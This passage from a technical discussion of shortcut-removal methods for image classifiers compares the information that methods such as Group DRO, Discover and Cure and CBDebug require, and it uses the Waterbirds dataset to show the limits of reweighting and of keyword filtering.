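| Removing gendered concepts | A language model's ratings, or the gender of the person in each training picture |
| Adversarial training | The gender of the person in each training picture |
| *Discover and Cure* | A bank of concepts that includes the shortcut or something similar |
| Concept list filtered by keywords | Picture descriptions that mention it |
| Group DRO | The group of every training picture |

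The keyword method used more information in practice than the table shows. Kim and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, which required knowing each picture's group.

CBDebug also assumes that a marked concept is irrelevant to every class. This assumption holds for water behind birds, but not for a concept that is a shortcut for one class and a real feature of another. "A stove" might be good evidence for frying and a misleading clue for washing dishes, but the user can only keep or delete it for both.

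Reweighting also needs training examples that are exceptions to the shortcut. Arbour and colleagues require that every combination of the two variables can occur. In Waterbirds, 56 training pictures, about 1%, show waterbirds on land. Without them, no picture would receive the weight of 14.7, and someone would have to photograph waterbirds on land or create such pictures artificially.
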